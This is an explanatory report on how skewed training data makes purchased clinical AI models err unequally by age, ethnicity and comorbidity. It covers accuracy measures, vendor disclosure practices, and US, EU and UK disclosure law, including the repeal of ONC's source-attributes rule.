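# Training-data bias in purchased clinical AI: unequal performance by age, ethnicity and comorbidity, and how hospitals can test for it

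## What a purchased clinical model does and how its accuracy is measured

Training-data bias in clinical AI is a model's tendency to make more errors, or different ones, on patients who were rare, missing or poorly recorded in the data it learned from. Hospitals that buy their models are especially exposed because the vendor (the company that sells or licenses the model) chooses which patients' data to train it on, and the hospital seldom learns who they were. Buying is also the norm. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their health records, and 80% of those users had models from their records software supplier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025) by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues.

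A clinical model is a formula, with anywhere from a few terms to millions, that turns a patient's data into an output. To build one, a vendor gathers the records or images of past patients (the training data) and attaches to each the outcome the model should predict (the label). A fitting procedure then adjusts the formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The choice of label matters as well as the choice of patients. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns against using a patient's medical costs as a stand-in for the need for care. A model with that label could predict costs very well and still misjudge which patients are most ill.

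### A risk score inside the health record

The Epic Deterioration Index is a typical risk score. Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, builds it into its records software, and hundreds of hospitals use it to identify inpatients who are about to get worse. Its label is a composite of calls to the rapid response team (staff who come to the ward when a patient is failing), transfers to intensive care, cardiopulmonary arrests and deaths in hospital. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital used the index.

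Suppose a 76-year-old woman is on one of Stanford's general wards with pneumonia. She is an invented patient, but the arrangements described here are real. Every 15 minutes the software takes 31 measures from her chart and computes a score from 0 to 100. At noon her score is 52. By 12.30, after a nurse charts worse vital signs and a blood result comes back, it is 66. Stanford set its alert threshold at 65, so her nurse and physician receive an automatic message with instructions to hold a short huddle and work through a checklist of possible causes. They might order a scan or watch her more closely. They might also decide that the score reflects something they already knew about and change nothing, since the protocol only requires them to consider preventive steps.

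This arrangement probably did some good. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score fell just above 65 with patients whose highest score fell just below it, reasoning that the two groups differ in little except the alert. They estimated that the rate of escalations (rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and arrests) was 10.4 percentage points lower at the threshold, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. They found no clear effect on deaths. The estimate covers the alert, the huddle and the checklist together, so the benefit can't be attributed to the score alone.

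### An imaging reader

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analyzes mammograms. It marks suspicious spots, scores each one from 1 to 100, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. In November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 2.1.0 as a reading aid for physicians, who are not to base decisions solely on its output.

A screening programme can also use such a score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. European programmes normally use two. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the group without AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

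### A language-model assistant

A language-model assistant produces text. Since September 2026 hospitals have been able to connect ChatGPT to their Epic records. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with references to the chart. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot place orders or change the record. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* leaves clinicians responsible for checking the source and making the decision.

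Models that generate free text don't produce a score to set a threshold on, so testers ask clinicians to rate the output instead. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 27 clinical uses and 4,363 ratings. OpenAI does not break down the remaining ratings, roughly 39, by type of patient.

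A related product, the AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. The safeguard is the physician's editing, but physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data from the vendor exactly as drafted. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* raises the problem that scribe developers do not disclose how their models work, so a buyer can judge only the output.

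### The accuracy measures, on 1,000 patients

Scores allow more exact measurement. In a hypothetical example, a deterioration model gives each of 1,000 inpatients a score and a predicted risk, and 50 of them later deteriorate.

| Score | Patients | Average predicted risk | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 30 | 60% | 12 | 18 |
| 65–79 | 70 | 30% | 14 | 56 |
| 40–64 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
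| 20–39 | 200 | 4% | 8 | 192 |
| 0–19 | 600 | 1% | 6 | 594 |
| All | 1,000 | | 50 | 950 |

With the threshold at 65, the model flags the 100 patients in the top two rows. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 26 of 50, or 52%. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged, here 876 of 950, or 92%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 26 of 100, or 26%. A nurse who answers the alerts will soon notice that about three in four are false. The 24 missed patients are much harder to notice, and they are counted in the sensitivity only if somebody follows every patient, flagged or not, for long enough to find out what happened.

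The length of follow-up can greatly change a model's measured sensitivity. The MASAI trial included cancers that surfaced in the two years after screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The FDA's summary gives Transpara a sensitivity of about 80% at a specificity of 97%, on a test set of biopsy-proven cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 54% at a specificity of 94% for Google's mammography system, compared with a sensitivity of 44% for the first radiologist on the same women. The researchers had 39 months of follow-up, so they counted many cancers that nobody had found at screening. A buyer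 can't rank products by sensitivities that were measured in different ways.

Someone has to choose the **threshold**. If it is lowered to 40 in the table, the model flags 200 patients and catches 36 of the 50 (72%), but false alarms rise from 74 to 164 and the positive predictive value falls to 18%. Real products show the same trade-off. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the Epic Deterioration Index in which raising the threshold from 41 to 54 cut sensitivity from 50% to 24% and raised positive predictive value from 6% to 14%. At Stanford's threshold of 65, which the hospital chose after a test on its own patients, both figures were about 20%. A threshold does not carry over from one product to another. Lunit's mammography reader also scores from 0 to 100, but its developer recommends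 recalling a woman at 10, the cut-off used in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and if a pair from the same row counts as half, the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Researchers can use AUROC to compare hospitals that have set different thresholds. But it measures only how well the model ranks patients, which is not what wards act on.

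**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. In the bottom three rows of the table, the two match exactly (1% of 600 is 6, and 6 patients deteriorated). In the top row, the model overestimated risk, predicting 60% when 12 of 30 patients (40%) deteriorated. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC at 0.83 because the order of the patients would not change, so a good AUROC is not evidence of good calibration. A score on a 0–100 scale is not necessarily a percentage risk. At Stanford, for example, only about one in five patients who reached 65 went on to an escalation. Published tests omit calibration more often than any other measure. Patel and colleagues wanted to include it but couldn't, because most of the studies they had gathered did not report it.

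All of these figures depend on the **case mix**, the make-up of a patient population by age, severity and illness. If the invented model keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but is used at a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 50, it raises about 10 true alerts and 76 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops from 26% to 12%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity change with the case mix too. At a threshold of 45, Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates the risk of death, had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among people aged 65 and over in the community.

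A single accuracy figure for all patients cannot show how well the model works for each subgroup, meaning patients who share a trait such as an age band, an ethnicity or a level of comorbidity (illness besides the one the model looks for). Suppose 50 patients deteriorated, 10 of them over 85, and the model caught 2 of those 10 and 24 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 20% in patients over 85 and 60% in the rest, but 52% overall.

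### Internal and external validation

A developer normally starts with internal validation, which means testing the model on records held back from training. These patients went to the same hospitals as the training patients, and the same staff coded their illnesses in the same way, so the test is a poor guide to how the model will perform elsewhere. External validation tests the finished model on patients from hospitals that had no part in building it. In *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models that predict kidney injury, the external AUROC was equal to or lower than the internal one in nearly every study that reported both. One model had an AUROC of 0.911 in internal validation and between 0.760 and 0.865 at four outside sites.

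Patel and colleagues pooled 22 external studies of Epic's models and compared the results with the figures in Epic's own documentation. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80. The readmission model scored 0.70 against Epic's 0.73, the model that predicts missed appointments 0.62 against 0.77, and the End-of-Life Care Index 0.76 against 0.89. The Epic Sepsis Model also scored below the range Epic reported.

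The training data may not explain all of that. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, and ranking people who are all gravely ill is harder than ranking a general population. Still, the one study of a general older population found 0.82, well below 0.89. The pooled averages also cover a wide range of results. In one study of seven hospitals, the AUROC of the Deterioration Index ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so a hospital that buys it based on an average of 0.80 could see a higher or lower figure. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, then offers them either as they are or refitted on the customer's own records.

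A model that does well on an external test may still need a new threshold for live use. Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the live data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

### What the buyer can and cannot see

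A hospital that buys a clinical model usually gets the score on its screens and a short fact sheet. It does not get the training data, and often it does not get the formula. When Cummings, Ansari and colleagues tested the Deterioration Index in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021), Epic had not published the model's structure, parameters or training method. By 2024 Gallo and colleagues could describe it as an ordinal logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of the 31 measures, but they did not give the weights. Epic's performance figures are in model briefs that only people with institutional access can open.

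The hospital does hold its own patients' scores and, in time, a record of what happened to those patients. That is enough to rebuild most of the table above for everyone or for any subgroup, with no knowledge of the formula. (The column of predicted risks is the exception, if the vendor supplies only a score.)

Imaging vendors publish somewhat more, though mostly about testing. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has a transparency form with fields for the number and ages of the training cases. The FDA's public summary for Transpara describes the training data as "a large database" of biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, but does not give the number of women, their ages or their countries. It gives much more detail about the test set, which had 10,207 examinations, 1,350 of them with cancer, from seven EU countries and the United States. A table of subgroups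 lists 37 cancers among Black women, 27 among Turkish women and 1,498 among women over 50. ScreenPoint states that performance did not deviate in any subgroup, but the summary does not include the sensitivity or the AUROC for any of them.

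## What vendors disclose about their training data, and what the law requires

Transpara's public summary is more detailed than most. The FDA posts a vendor-written summary for nearly every AI device it allows on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices that the agency cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) gave the patients' demographic characteristics, and 60 (8.7%) compared the device's performance between subgroups. Of those 60, 49 compared men with women, 37 compared age groups and 17 compared racial or ethnic groups.

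A second team read 692 summaries from almost the same period. It found some demographic information in 153 (22.1%), ages in 134 (19.4%), race or ethnicity in 25 (3.6%), and anything on income or social position in 6 (0.9%). The 22.1% is about five times the share Lin and colleagues reported, probably because they counted only summaries that gave race or ethnicity. They sorted all 31 of their positive cases by the share of minority patients, which would have required that information. If so, the two teams roughly agree that about one summary in 25 gives race or ethnicity.

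Reporting has improved since then but is still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024, a record year, and puts the share that reported race or ethnicity at 15.5%, about four times the earlier rate. One device in six came with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the vendor update the model within agreed limits without a new FDA submission. A hospital that buys such a product may need to ask about the training data more than once.

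### What the published studies add

Buyers can also look for subgroup results in medical journals. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, searched PubMed and a public register of AI products and found 545 studies testing 252 commercial radiology products. They checked whether each study gave the sex, age and ethnic make-up of its patients, and whether it reported accuracy for each group. Only 77 studies, covering 52 products, did both, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). So only about one in five of the products had any published subgroup result with the patient numbers to go with it.

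Most of those results concern sex or age. Of the 61 qualifying studies that appeared by the end of 2023, seven gave results by race or ethnicity. The share of studies with subgroup results has not grown. Many of the datasets are too small to show a difference between the sexes, let alone between ethnic groups.

Walston and colleagues also calculated the lowest sensitivity that a product could have in a subgroup, given its overall sensitivity. If the overall sensitivity is *S* and the subgroup makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*, which occurs when every missed patient belongs to that subgroup. In the datasets that recorded ethnicity, the typical share was 65% for White patients, 14% for Asian patients and 10% for Black patients. Assuming that the disease is equally common in each group, a product with an overall sensitivity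 of 90% could be missing at most 15% of the White patients with the disease, but 71% of the Asian patients and all of the Black patients. No real product is likely to be anywhere near that limit, but the overall figure does not rule it out, and for most products the vendor publishes only the overall figure.

Disclosure is worst for comorbidity. No review appears to have counted how often vendors report it. The closest evidence is from Lin and colleagues, who found that five of 691 devices had performance compared by body mass index and one by diabetes. Walston and colleagues were looking for missing subgroup results, but their data sheet had columns for sex, age and ethnicity and none for other illnesses.

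### Why the figures are missing

A public summary may omit a trait because nobody recorded it. Image files normally include a patient's age and sex, but ethnicity, if recorded at all, is in the hospital's own records. An archive that removes names before sharing scans may also remove much other information. If the vendor has no ethnicity data, the buyer can learn how the product performs in each ethnic group only by testing it on patients whose ethnicity is recorded.

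In other cases somebody has the figure and left it out. There is good evidence of this for dementia software. Krista Chen and colleagues looked at 24 FDA-authorized devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, most of which measure the volume of brain structures on scans. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* reports that for 12 of them the researchers found no public information on training or validation data at all. For the other 12 they compared the FDA summaries with journal articles:

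| Devices for which the source gives... | FDA summaries | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| any training data | 10 | 5 |
| age of training patients | 2 | 4 |
| race or ethnicity of training patients | 0 | 1 |
| any validation data | 2 | 10 |
| age of validation patients | 0 | 8 |
| race or ethnicity of validation patients | 1 | 0 |

No FDA summary gave the ages of the validation patients, although the articles gave them for eight devices. Ten summaries mentioned training data, but only two gave the patients' ages. Of the 24 devices, 23 had incomplete reporting, and no vendor explained why. Lin and colleagues caution that a summary does not always contain everything the vendor submitted, so the FDA may know more than it publishes. A hospital can ask for any figure that is missing.

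The most common practice is probably to describe the test patients and say almost nothing about the training patients, as in Transpara's summary. In January 2023 researchers reviewed everything public on 14 radiology products of medium to high risk on the European market, including the vendors' websites, journal articles and the EU's device database. Vendors had published performance results for ten products, but they had published anything on where the training data came from for only five, and the period in which the data were collected for three. Transpara was one of the five, and its vendor had named the country, which the later FDA summary omits. Only four products had entries in the EU database, and none of those entries documented design, development or testing.

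The FDA counts may hide the same pattern. Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that 53.3% of summaries lacked a "training sample size", but in the body of the paper this is the share that lacked a study size, and the median study size is 300 patients. A vendor is unlikely to train an image reader on 300 patients, so most of these numbers probably describe test sets. The share of summaries that give the size of the training set is therefore likely to be well below half.

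If a product was tested well, the make-up of its training data matters little for subgroups that are well represented in the test set. Sensitivity measured on several hundred cancers in women over 50 is better evidence of how the product performs for them than any description of the training data. But the Transpara test set had 37 cancers among Black women, too few to establish how well the product works for them. When a subgroup's numbers are that small, the make-up of the training data is one of the few clues a buyer has about where the product might fail.

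### The vendors' reasons

Vendors that withhold details about their training data most often cite trade secrecy. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorized devices and note that many manufacturers withhold details of their algorithms as intellectual property. About 16% of the devices had no AI-specific detail in their documents. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the algorithm, and perhaps the names of the hospitals that supplied the data, since a rival could sign up the same hospitals, but a poor reason to withhold a table of ages and ethnic groups, because nobody could rebuild a model from it. Companies that compete in the same market also differ widely in how much they think they need to hide. The study of the 14 European products scored each one on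 55 questions about transparency. Vara, a mammography product, got 61% of the available points, while SenseCare Lung Pro, which reads chest CT scans, got 6%, and the median was 29%.

Privacy is an even weaker reason for withholding subgroup counts. A count of 4,000 men aged 60 to 69 identifies nobody, and although a count of one might, the usual remedy is to replace very small numbers with "fewer than ten". The buyer loses almost nothing, because "fewer than ten" still shows that the subgroup was practically absent.

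Missing ethnicity records are the best of the three reasons. European data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive information, many hospitals don't ask for it, and those that do use different categories. The Transpara test set, for instance, had a category for Turkish women, which few American hospitals would have. A vendor that buys scans from a dozen countries may be unable to produce a single table of patients' ethnicity. It can still disclose this and report patients' country, age and sex, which it nearly always has.

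An international group led from Birmingham, England, published the voluntary STANDING Together recommendations in December 2024, after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who compile health datasets, who should document where the data came from, which groups are included, which are missing and why, and how staff recorded or assigned traits such as ethnicity. The other eleven are for people who use the datasets, including vendors, who should work out in advance which groups the product might serve badly, test it on those groups and report the limits of their findings. A vendor that followed the recommendations would tell the buyer whether missing information was never recorded or just not published.

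### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK requires a vendor to tell the public which patients' data a clinical model was trained on. Some laws require vendors to tell a regulator or the hospital, and others put a duty on the hospital instead of the vendor.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it covers | Who gets the information | Status |
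|---|---|---|---|---|
| US source attributes (HTI-1) | Vendors of certified record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data | The hospital's users | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Vendors seeking authorization | Training data, test data and subgroup results | The FDA, and in part the public | Advisory |
| US non-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Hospitals that take federal money | Finding and reducing discrimination by decision tools | Federal investigators, if they ask | In force |
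| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Vendors, and hospitals to a lesser extent | Representative data, a search for bias, monitoring in use | Assessors and authorities, and in part the hospital | Postponed to August 2028 for medical devices |
| UK medical device regulations | Vendors | Safety and performance, with no specific rule on training data | The regulator or an approved assessor | In force |
| UK public sector equality duty | NHS bodies | Regard for equality when they adopt a tool | The courts, if somebody sues | In force |

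#### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required vendors to show users 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supply with the software. These include who built the tool and who funded its development, its intended population, its known risks, how the vendor validated it and how well it performs. Several attributes describe the training data, including the criteria for including patients, how representative the patients were by traits such as race, ethnicity, sex and age, and how relevant the data are to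 the place where the tool will run.

The rule was the closest thing to a training-data label that any of the three jurisdictions had in force. But the information went only to users, not to the public, which is why Epic can keep its model briefs behind a login. The rule was also less strict about models that a hospital gets from another company and connects to its record software. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC dropped a proposal to have the software clearly indicate when another party's source attributes were unavailable. A user might therefore see a gap and not know what it meant.

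In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the requirement as part of HTI-5, a rule that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The law firm Reed Smith attributes the AI part of the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as well short of the overhaul that ONC first planned. But it still abolished the source attributes requirement and vendors' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026, so vendors must still give hospitals the full list of source attributes for the next three weeks.

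ONC's reasons for the removal, given in the final rule, were that clinicians seldom opened the information while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a health-care newsletter article, adds that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. The health department puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but that figure covers all the changes in the rule, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade body, welcomed the rule in general terms.

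#### The two rules that ONC pointed to

The first of these is the FDA's regime for medical devices, which covers software that reads images. Nearly all such software reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the vendor shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that vendors describe their training and test data, explain how well each matches the intended patients, report performance by subgroup, and summarize this for users, for example in a short "model card". FDA guidance is not binding, and a vendor may satisfy the agency in some other way.

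Many of the tools that the source attributes covered are not subject to FDA review. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, provided that clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. According to Nonalgorithmic, the non-discrimination rule is the only federal rule left for many tools inside the health record, because they fall outside device review. The FDA does collect adverse event reports on devices after they go on sale, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* finds that the reports for devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 contain nothing on how representative the training data were.

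The non-discrimination rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to health-care organizations that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. Its section on decision tools (45 CFR 92.210) prohibits hospitals from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of those traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find.

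The words "as an input" limit which tools are covered. The rule clearly covers a deterioration score that takes a patient's age into account, but not an image reader that receives only pixels, even if its vendor trained it almost entirely on White women in their sixties. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the image reader, but the hospital has no specific duty to check it for bias. Comorbidity is also outside the rule, except where an illness amounts to a disability.

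When source attributes were new, the government advised hospitals to read them to find out what goes into a vendor's tool. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presents them as information that can help clinicians comply with the non-discrimination rule, and urges clinicians to tell their vendor to "show me the source attributes!" After 28 December the vendor will no longer have to supply this information, but the hospital will still have to comply with the rule.

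#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most demanding rules on training data, but hospitals cannot rely on them yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers most diagnostic software. Vendors of high-risk products must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to where and for whom they intend the product to be used. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination. The Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions, which partly answers the complaint that European privacy law makes the check impossible.

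All of this goes into a technical file for the assessors and the authorities. Hospitals get the instructions for use, which must cover accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data. How much hospitals learn about the last two will depend largely on how vendors interpret "where appropriate". Hospitals, which the Act calls deployers, will have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the product, monitor how it works and tell the vendor about risks. If they control the data that go into the product, they must ensure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

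These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to move the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that triages emergency patients, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties may never apply to devices in full, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly.

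A separate duty already applies to language models. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The summary lists sources such as public datasets, licensed collections and crawled websites. A hospital can't learn from it whether a note-writing assistant was trained on many records of patients over 85.

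#### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates clinical AI under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate the technology and have no specific rule on training data or subgroup performance. Vendors must demonstrate safety and performance to an approved assessor, or certify these themselves for the lowest-risk products, and the evidence stays private. The regulator, the MHRA, also accepts many products based on their European approval. Since June 2025, vendors have had to monitor devices in use more systematically, which could reveal a subgroup failure if anyone breaks the results down by subgroup.

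In Britain, equality law puts stronger pressure on hospitals to test. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies, including NHS trusts, must give due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to a police force using facial-recognition software whose vendor would not reveal the training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found the vendor's position understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who had never taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. Because the same duty applies to NHS trusts, a trust that buys a model without knowing its training data and doesn't test it would be in a weak position if a patient sued.

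### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The case for requiring disclosure by law starts with the poor record of voluntary disclosure. Walston and colleagues found no upward trend in subgroup reporting, despite years of calls for it from researchers, journals and regulators. The FDA summaries did improve after 2020, when the agency began to press vendors on transparency and bias, which at least hints that pressure from a regulator works better than appeals. A general rule also helps small hospitals. A large academic center can refuse to buy until the vendor answers its questions, but a rural hospital with one IT manager can't, and its patients may well be least like those in the training data.

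ONC counters that hardly anyone read the source attributes. That is probably true of clinicians on the ward, but commenters on the rule replied that the main readers were the teams who buy the tools and oversee their safety. Evidence about nurses and doctors is of little help in judging whether those teams used the attributes, and a purchasing committee could avoid a bad contract by reading them just once.

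The cost argument is harder to dismiss. Vendors must compile 31 fields for every tool and keep them current, and some of the fields have little to do with safety. Some also worry that rules slow the supply of useful products. Loganathan and colleagues link a fall in EU approvals of AI devices to the EU's risk-based approach. The AI Act can hardly be the direct cause, though, because its duties for medical devices do not yet apply. The older device regulations are a more likely cause.

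The best objection to training-data labels is that they may reassure people who ought to be testing. A model trained on a representative set of patients can still do badly in one subgroup, because the disease looks different there or the labels are worse, and a model with a narrow training set may carry over surprisingly well. Measured performance is therefore better evidence than a description of the training data. Medicare's experiment with AI in prior authorization (deciding in advance whether to pay for a treatment) shows what measurement can reveal. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to the records that Nonalgorithmic cites. No list of training data would have revealed that clinicians would approve more than half of the requests the software did not.

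Still, hospitals need disclosure as well as testing, especially for small patient groups. A hospital that sees six patients a year from some ethnic minority can't measure a model's sensitivity in them. It can only ask whether the vendor had enough such patients in training or testing. The vendor could answer with a short table instead of 31 fields, listing the number of patients by age band, sex, ethnicity and country, with "not recorded" as a permitted entry, along with the number who had the disease and the model's sensitivity and specificity in each group. A row for patients with several illnesses would fill the gap on comorbidity. A rule that required only this table would be easy to comply with and easier to justify than the one ONC has just repealed.

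Until such a rule exists, American hospitals will have to get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. This should not be difficult for tools that came with certified record software, because the vendors already had to compile the information for 2025.

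## How skewed training data produces unequal errors

Data can make a model fail some patients more than others in four common ways. The vendor may have trained the model on too few patients like them, which a hospital could check with a table of training patients by age, sex and ethnicity. The illness may look different in one group, or another illness may hide it. The label may be a worse stand-in for the real outcome in some patients than in others. Or a device may measure some patients less accurately.

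### Too few examples

Each training patient normally counts once when the fitting procedure adds up a model's errors, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has roughly 5% of the influence. In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how patterns common in the majority then dominate, and how the model may treat a warning sign specific to a small group as noise.

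For example, a hypothetical model might classify patients as ill when a single blood marker is above a cut-off set during training. In the majority group, the marker averages 4 in healthy patients and 8 in ill patients, while in the minority group it averages 2 and 6. Individual values vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and half the patients in each group are ill. The best cut-off is halfway between a group's two averages, which is 6 for the majority alone and 4 for the minority alone.

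If 95% of the training patients belong to the majority, the single cut-off with the fewest errors is about 5.9. Lowering it further would catch more ill minority patients, but the extra false alarms in the majority would outnumber the missed cases it prevented. The table shows the results when a hospital with the same mix uses the model on 10,000 patients.

| Cut-off | Ill majority patients missed (of 4,750) | Healthy majority patients flagged (of 4,750) | Ill minority patients missed (of 250) | Healthy minority patients flagged (of 250) | All errors |
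|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 for everyone | 85 | 136 | 115 | 0 | 336 |
| 5 for everyone | 6 | 754 | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| 6 for the majority, 4 for the minority | 108 | 108 | 6 | 6 | 228 |

At a threshold of 5.9, the model catches 98% of ill majority patients but 54% of ill minority patients. Its overall sensitivity is still 96% because minority patients make up only one in 20 of the ill patients, yet they account for more than half of those the model misses.

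Adding minority patients to the training data until the two groups are equal in size mostly moves errors from one group to the other, because no single cut-off suits both. The best single cut-off is then 5, which catches 84% of the ill minority patients but flags 16% of the healthy majority patients, up from 3%. The total number of errors in the same hospital more than doubles.

The model avoids this trade-off only if it can tell the groups apart, so that it can use 6 for one group and 4 for the other. It then catches 98% of the ill patients in both. To do this, it needs only enough minority patients to place the second cut-off, not balanced data. With a single marker, very few are enough. A cut-off estimated from ten ill and ten healthy minority patients would typically be off by about 0.2. A model that reads mammograms has to estimate millions of values instead of one, so it needs far more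 examples.

#### Can a model tell the groups apart?

A risk score can account for differences between groups if its developers include the relevant information. Heart-risk scores have long been less accurate for some groups than for others. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that the American Framingham score predicted well for White people of European descent but was less reliable for groups missing from its data. SCORE2, a newer European score, divides the continent into four regions and adjusts to the average risk in each. In the Netherlands it performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin, whose risk the regional average may not reflect. Zhao and colleagues describe how the developers of the British QRISK scores included ethnicity, deprivation and other illnesses as inputs and checked calibration in each subgroup.

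Adding a patient's group as an input can also do harm. Were and colleagues cite a long-used formula for kidney function that included a correction for race. It overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which delayed their referral to specialists.

An AI model that reads medical images may be able to infer a patient's ethnicity from the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, trained models to predict which group a patient belonged to from the image alone. On chest X-rays, the models separated men from women with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, and White from non-White patients with an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.95. On photographs of the retina, the AUROC for sex was only 0.64. A chest X-ray product could therefore perform differently by race even if nobody entered the patient's race.

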